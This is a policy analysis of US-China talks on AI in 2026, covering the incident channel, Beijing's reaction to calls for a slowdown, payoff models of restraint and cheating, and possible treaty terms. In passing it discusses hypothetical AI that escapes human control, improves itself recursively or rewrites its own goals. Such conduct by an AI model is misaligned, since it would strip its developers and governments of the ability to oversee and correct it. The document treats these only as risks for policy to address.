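Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held one round of AI talks, through diplomatic and scientific channels, after a 2023 summit near San Francisco. Trade negotiators now coordinate most AI issues, according to a Reuters report cited in Fudan University's analysis. According to the analysis, this is likely to make the channel steadier, because the trade teams meet often, but also to pull the talks towards trade questions such as export controls.

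In July, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) described plans for the first AI talks under the Trump administration, to take place before Xi's visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he focused on creating a channel for AI emergencies.

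Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). The White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz notes that neither government made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each would tell the other.

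Bessent described the plan in more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

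The two presidents met again in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit of 18–19 November. They agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. But neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
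| May | Agreement in Beijing to hold government talks on AI | Nothing |
| 24–25 September | Super Intelligence Dialogue and incident channel | Nothing |
| 10 November | Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods | Nothing, though better tests could inform later limits |
| November | Shenzhen statement on military AI | How armed forces use AI in major decisions |

The Shenzhen statement is the only step that restricts anything, and it restricts only how AI is used. Both armed forces could follow it while their countries trained stronger models as fast as possible.

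It is unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue has formally met. In September, the White House said the "next meeting" would be held by November, which suggests that it counted the talks before the summit as the first. Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. But *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI there. Neither government is known to have published a list of reportable incidents or a shared testing method.

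Relations outside these talks stayed tense. In October, less than a month after the Washington summit, China's commerce ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The same trade officials may therefore have to discuss both AI accidents and AI sanctions, and a dispute over sanctions could easily delay the work on accidents.

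### Beijing's answer to the slowdown calls

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, twelve days before the Washington summit, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman quickly endorsed it. China's foreign ministry responded two days later. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody. Guo called for open and inclusive development but did not say whether China would consider slowing down.

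State media were harsher. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a Global Times editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Xiao Qian, who works on international AI governance at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that Anthropic wanted to protect its advantage against growing competition from Chinese open-source models.

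The commerce ministry may not have commented on the essay at all. Stan reported the ministry's accusation of "technological hegemony" as a reply to Amodei, but the ministry had used nearly the same words in a statement on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. In that statement, carried in Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry rejected American claims that Chinese companies were copying US models through distillation. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but also offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI risks on the basis of equality. The ministry's remarks are therefore better evidence about the dispute over distillation than about how Beijing would receive an offer of restraint.

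The fullest Chinese response to slowing down came on 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong organised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. By then Amodei and Altman had both said that their companies had slowed some of their own work, and Altman had added that this put them at a real competitive disadvantage. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, was not persuaded. "Development is paramount," he said, according to Kanchwala. He thought regulators should not hold back progress because of any single worry.

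Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. The comparison helps the case against a slowdown because it leaves out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Aviation has no equivalent. The panel spent much of its time on this possibility, and the panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with it.

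Gao and Gong advise the government or run institutions close to it, so their views probably fall within what officials find acceptable. But they do not speak for the leadership, and they were responding to executives. No American president has yet offered China a mutual slowdown, so nobody has seen how Beijing would respond.

### Would pacing keep China in second place?

The most specific Chinese objection is that Amodei wants China to slow down while the United States pulls further ahead. He wrote in his essay that export controls and related measures could slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", but also that controlling the pace of AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called these two aims contradictory in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven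 by commercial interests* (2026).

They are not strictly contradictory, since a government could use a lead to bargain for a mutual slowdown. But a Chinese official reading the essay would see little reason to accept one. China would slow down now and, because the controls would continue, would have fewer chips than it wanted when the slowdown ended.

How much this matters depends on what China expects to happen without an agreement. Suppose China is three months behind the United States. If its laboratories could advance at 125 percent of American speed, they would catch up in a year, and an agreement that held both countries to the same pace would prevent that. If chip controls held China to 75 percent of American speed, it would instead be six months behind after a year of racing. An agreement that held both countries to half of American speed would then be better for China, because it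 would keep the gap at three months.

An equal slowdown therefore appeals to a follower that is losing ground but not to one that is gaining. Much Chinese commentary assumes that China is gaining. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. The article also quotes Ma Jihua, a telecom industry analyst, as saying that a leader struggling to stay in front naturally wants its competitors to slow down.

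Chinese developers who work with the hardware are less confident. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that they repeatedly described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese companies still trained frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they used through partners abroad. If Washington can close off that access, as it began to do in November, Chinese leaders may see an equal slowdown as the better option. They might instead spend more on their own chips and refuse to talk. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

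Fear of permanent second place can undo the effect of domestic pressure. In the simple game described earlier, a government with a domestic cost of 5 gets −1 by racing alone and 0 if both sides show restraint, so it prefers restraint. If China valued restraint in second place at −2, it would prefer to race even with that domestic cost. Washington would then have to offer China something worth more than 1, such as supervised access to computing power, to make restraint the better choice again.

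Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to frontier compute. One answer is that Washington could keep its controls until China accepted an agreement, then relax some of them as inspectors confirmed compliance. China would still start behind the United States, but the agreement would not require it to fall further behind.

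### Does American politics look sincere from China?

A change in American politics can make an offer credible only if people in Beijing notice the change and interpret it as a loss of interest in racing. But Qi quotes several Chinese experts who discussed the American debate in September and thought that the executives calling for a slowdown and the officials rejecting one both wanted to hold China back. Ma said, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," and predicted that the talk of slowing down would not become policy.

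The Global Times article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) also compared what the companies said with what they did. It listed Anthropic's purchases of computing power, including a $35 billion deal with Lambda, a $45 billion deal with Nscale and more than $100 billion promised to Amazon over ten years. It also noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in early September, only days before Altman endorsed the slowdown. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought the companies' leaders wanted to turn a temporary lead into permanent barriers against competitors.

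This test is fair, and close to the one that theories of costly signals recommend, but it is incomplete. A company can buy chips to serve customers or study safety, and a government offering conditional restraint would want a reserve of them in any case. A rival that treated every purchase of chips as proof of bad faith could never accept such an offer. Inspections of how a company used its chips would be better evidence of whether the offer was made in good faith than a list of contracts.

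Asia Times reports that many Chinese commentators also took Washington's interest in AI talks as a sign that it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries in July. A Chinese official who believed this would have a reason to wait for better terms, so an American government that seemed eager for a deal might get less from Beijing than one that seemed indifferent.

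These comments come from English-language reports, many in state media that write for foreign readers, so they are a poor guide to what analysts tell Chinese leaders in private. They also predate the November midterms and concern executives and officials, not voters, so they do not show whether anyone in Beijing has drawn conclusions from the votes against data centres or the new Congress. The last step in the argument, that political change in America would make American offers of restraint credible to China, therefore remains a hypothesis.

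The commentary gives some idea of what might persuade a Chinese sceptic. Most of the suspicion concerns companies that would profit from slower competitors. If those companies had spent millions trying to defeat limits on training and Congress imposed them anyway, the limits would be harder to dismiss as a commercial scheme. A coalition hostile to AI companies could therefore make a more believable offer than Amodei can. But if the same Congress also tightened the chip controls, sceptics would still accuse the United States of holding China back.

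### What China wants from AI

China's main AI programme, AI Plus, gives it some reason to care less about frontier gains because the plan gives priority to spreading AI through the economy. It aims for AI agents to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* (2026). China could keep pursuing those targets under a limit on training.

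China also competes well with models that are not the best in the world. Shen (2026), in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, reports that experts see China as ahead in everyday applications. In an analysis that Qi quotes, JPMorgan said the United States still led in capability while China competed on cost, openness and distribution. According to Global Times, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If an agreement kept both countries' best models from improving, customers would have less reason to pay extra for American ones. Price would matter more, which could help Chinese companies.

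Others in China think leading at the frontier of AI is decisive. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, reports a Chinese academic's warning that the country must not lose, because losing could reduce its national power and might even shift leverage over Taiwan. A leader who held this view would see the AI Plus plan as an addition to the race, and would not accept second place in exchange for faster adoption at home.

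The leadership's concern for stability points toward more caution. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi spoke of "loss of control" over AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls this his first known mention of that danger specifically for AI. Xi also called for new laws, risk-monitoring systems and emergency procedures. According to the Associated Press, the head of the Ministry of State Security has asked for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

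What Xi wants to control is less certain. Arcesati points out that Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In an essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theory journal, control included preserving human judgment and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a meaningful change in the leadership's attitude and links it to improvements in Chinese models. When those models lagged, she writes, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. She adds that the change could be opportunistic, since China wants other countries to accept it as a leader in governing AI.

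Large job losses could also worry Beijing, which values stability. But Beijing, like Washington, could respond by limiting how employers use AI while its laboratories keep training stronger models.

### The state and its laboratories

If China's leaders decided on restraint, they would have fewer opponents to overcome than an American president. They would not have to win two-thirds of a senate vote or defend their orders before independent courts, but they would still have to bargain with ministries, security services, provincial governments and companies.

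China's current rules are modest, however. It has no comprehensive AI law, though according to Kanchwala, Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one. Existing rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Lu writes that they focus on applications and place few requirements on the developers of the underlying models. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Both would be controls on deployment, like those Washington used in June.

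Beijing has also been slow to restrict open-weight models. Lab leaders at the July conference said they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing them, according to Asia Society, even as news reports suggested Beijing was considering export restrictions. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, but exempted technology already made public through open-source releases, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Part of the reason for the hesitation, according to Schaefer, is that cheap open models give China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology.

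Beijing may also find it harder to supervise a Chinese company that rents chips in another country than one that trains at home. Washington can monitor training abroad more easily, because American suppliers and friendly governments can see more of an overseas data centre than of one inside China. Closing off overseas compute slows Chinese laboratories but gives them a reason to move their training to places that outsiders cannot easily inspect.

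Some senior Chinese scientists could argue for caution from inside the system. logogram's newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* identifies three of the most vocal on safety. Huang Tiejun heads the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, Zhou Bowen heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is also state-backed, and Zhang Bo is a professor at Tsinghua. People in such positions can reach officials more easily than outside critics can. But a scientist can worry about the dangers of AI and still oppose a slowdown. Evgeny Velikhov's experience in the Soviet Union also suggests that these scientists would need a leader who already wanted to listen.

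### Can Beijing cheat while American companies obey?

In July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg argued that under a slowdown the law would bind American firms while Beijing remained free to cheat. The difference is real, because an American laboratory that broke a statute would risk lawsuits and exposure by whistleblowers or reporters. A Chinese laboratory that broke an agreement on the government's orders would face none of these at home, and its employees could go to prison for revealing the violation. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a closed state can hide a violation.

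The argument applies less to the United States today, because no American law yet limits the speed of training. It also leaves out classified government projects, which a law on private companies would not cover. Chinese officials could add that the United States withdrew from the Iran deal. So each side would have reason to doubt that the other's legal system would enforce the agreement.

Supporters of an agreement reply that verification can replace trust. It does not have to be perfect. Take the simple game again, and suppose that China's domestic cost of racing is still only 1. China gets 3 in a year when it races alone, −4 when both race, and 0 when it complies. If inspectors have a chance *v* of catching a violation early enough for the United States to race that year too, China's expected payoff from cheating is

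3(1 − *v*) − 4*v* = 3 − 7*v*.

Cheating is worse than complying if *v* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. If China's domestic cost rose to 3, that threshold would fall to 1/7, or about 14 percent. In this example, a fairly small change in Chinese politics would greatly reduce what inspectors would have to achieve.

But inspectors would be much more likely to notice a large new cluster of chips than a better training method, so a Chinese government that wanted to cheat would work on better training methods. The objection is therefore weak against a limit on large training runs and strong against a limit on algorithmic research. It gives Washington a reason to demand inspection rights and refuse any limit it could not check, but not to reject every agreement.

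The other reply is that China has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that, in theory, AI that escaped human control would threaten both China and the United States, but disagreed about how likely such an escape was. At the September summit, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control.

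Even if both governments want AI to be safe, either might still cheat, because each may trust its own laboratories and fear only the other's. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes strong joint action very difficult. Fear of an accident would deter a secret Chinese project only if Chinese leaders thought their own scientists could lose control of it. Xi's reference to loss of control is some evidence that they might think so. Tests or accidents involving Chinese models would be better evidence, especially if Chinese scientists reported them to the leadership.

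### Terms that Beijing might accept

Gao Wen's remarks in Hong Kong suggest one place to begin. He rejected a general slowdown but said restrictions should apply to systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. In his latest essay, Amodei asks for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The proposals differ, since an AI system can help build a stronger successor without changing its own goals. But both target AI that can change beyond what its developers intended, and limiting such systems would leave most Chinese companies free to develop and sell their products.

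A narrow limit of this kind would be hard to verify. Inspectors would need to know how much of a laboratory's research its AI systems were doing, and they could not learn that from satellites or chip counts. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who moderated the Hong Kong discussion, warned that even leading developers may be unable to predict when a model will exceed its limits. The two governments might therefore also have to cap large training runs, which Chinese officials would find harder to accept.

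Equal treatment would matter too. In his July speech, Xi opposed placing one country's security above that of others, according to *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). He has also urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI. An offer that described China as a danger to contain would be hard for any Chinese leader to defend at home. Washington could propose the same limits, inspection rights and penalties for both countries without giving up its lead. An American president would find it harder to let Chinese-approved inspectors into American laboratories, but Beijing would probably insist on this if Chinese laboratories had to admit foreign inspectors.

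Gong Ke proposed a smaller step that both governments have already partly accepted. He wants them to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report through the new channel. This would not slow anyone's AI development, but it would show whether Chinese ministries can get accurate reports from their own companies and whether they will share embarrassing news with Washington. A stricter agreement would require both.

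The two presidents may have another chance to settle those definitions in December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami. An agreement there on reportable incidents would be the Super Intelligence Dialogue's first practical result, but it would be weak evidence that Beijing was ready to slow down, because China could report every accident promptly while developing AI as fast as it can. An offer by either side to let the other inspect one of its large data centres would be much stronger evidence. Neither has publicly made such an offer.
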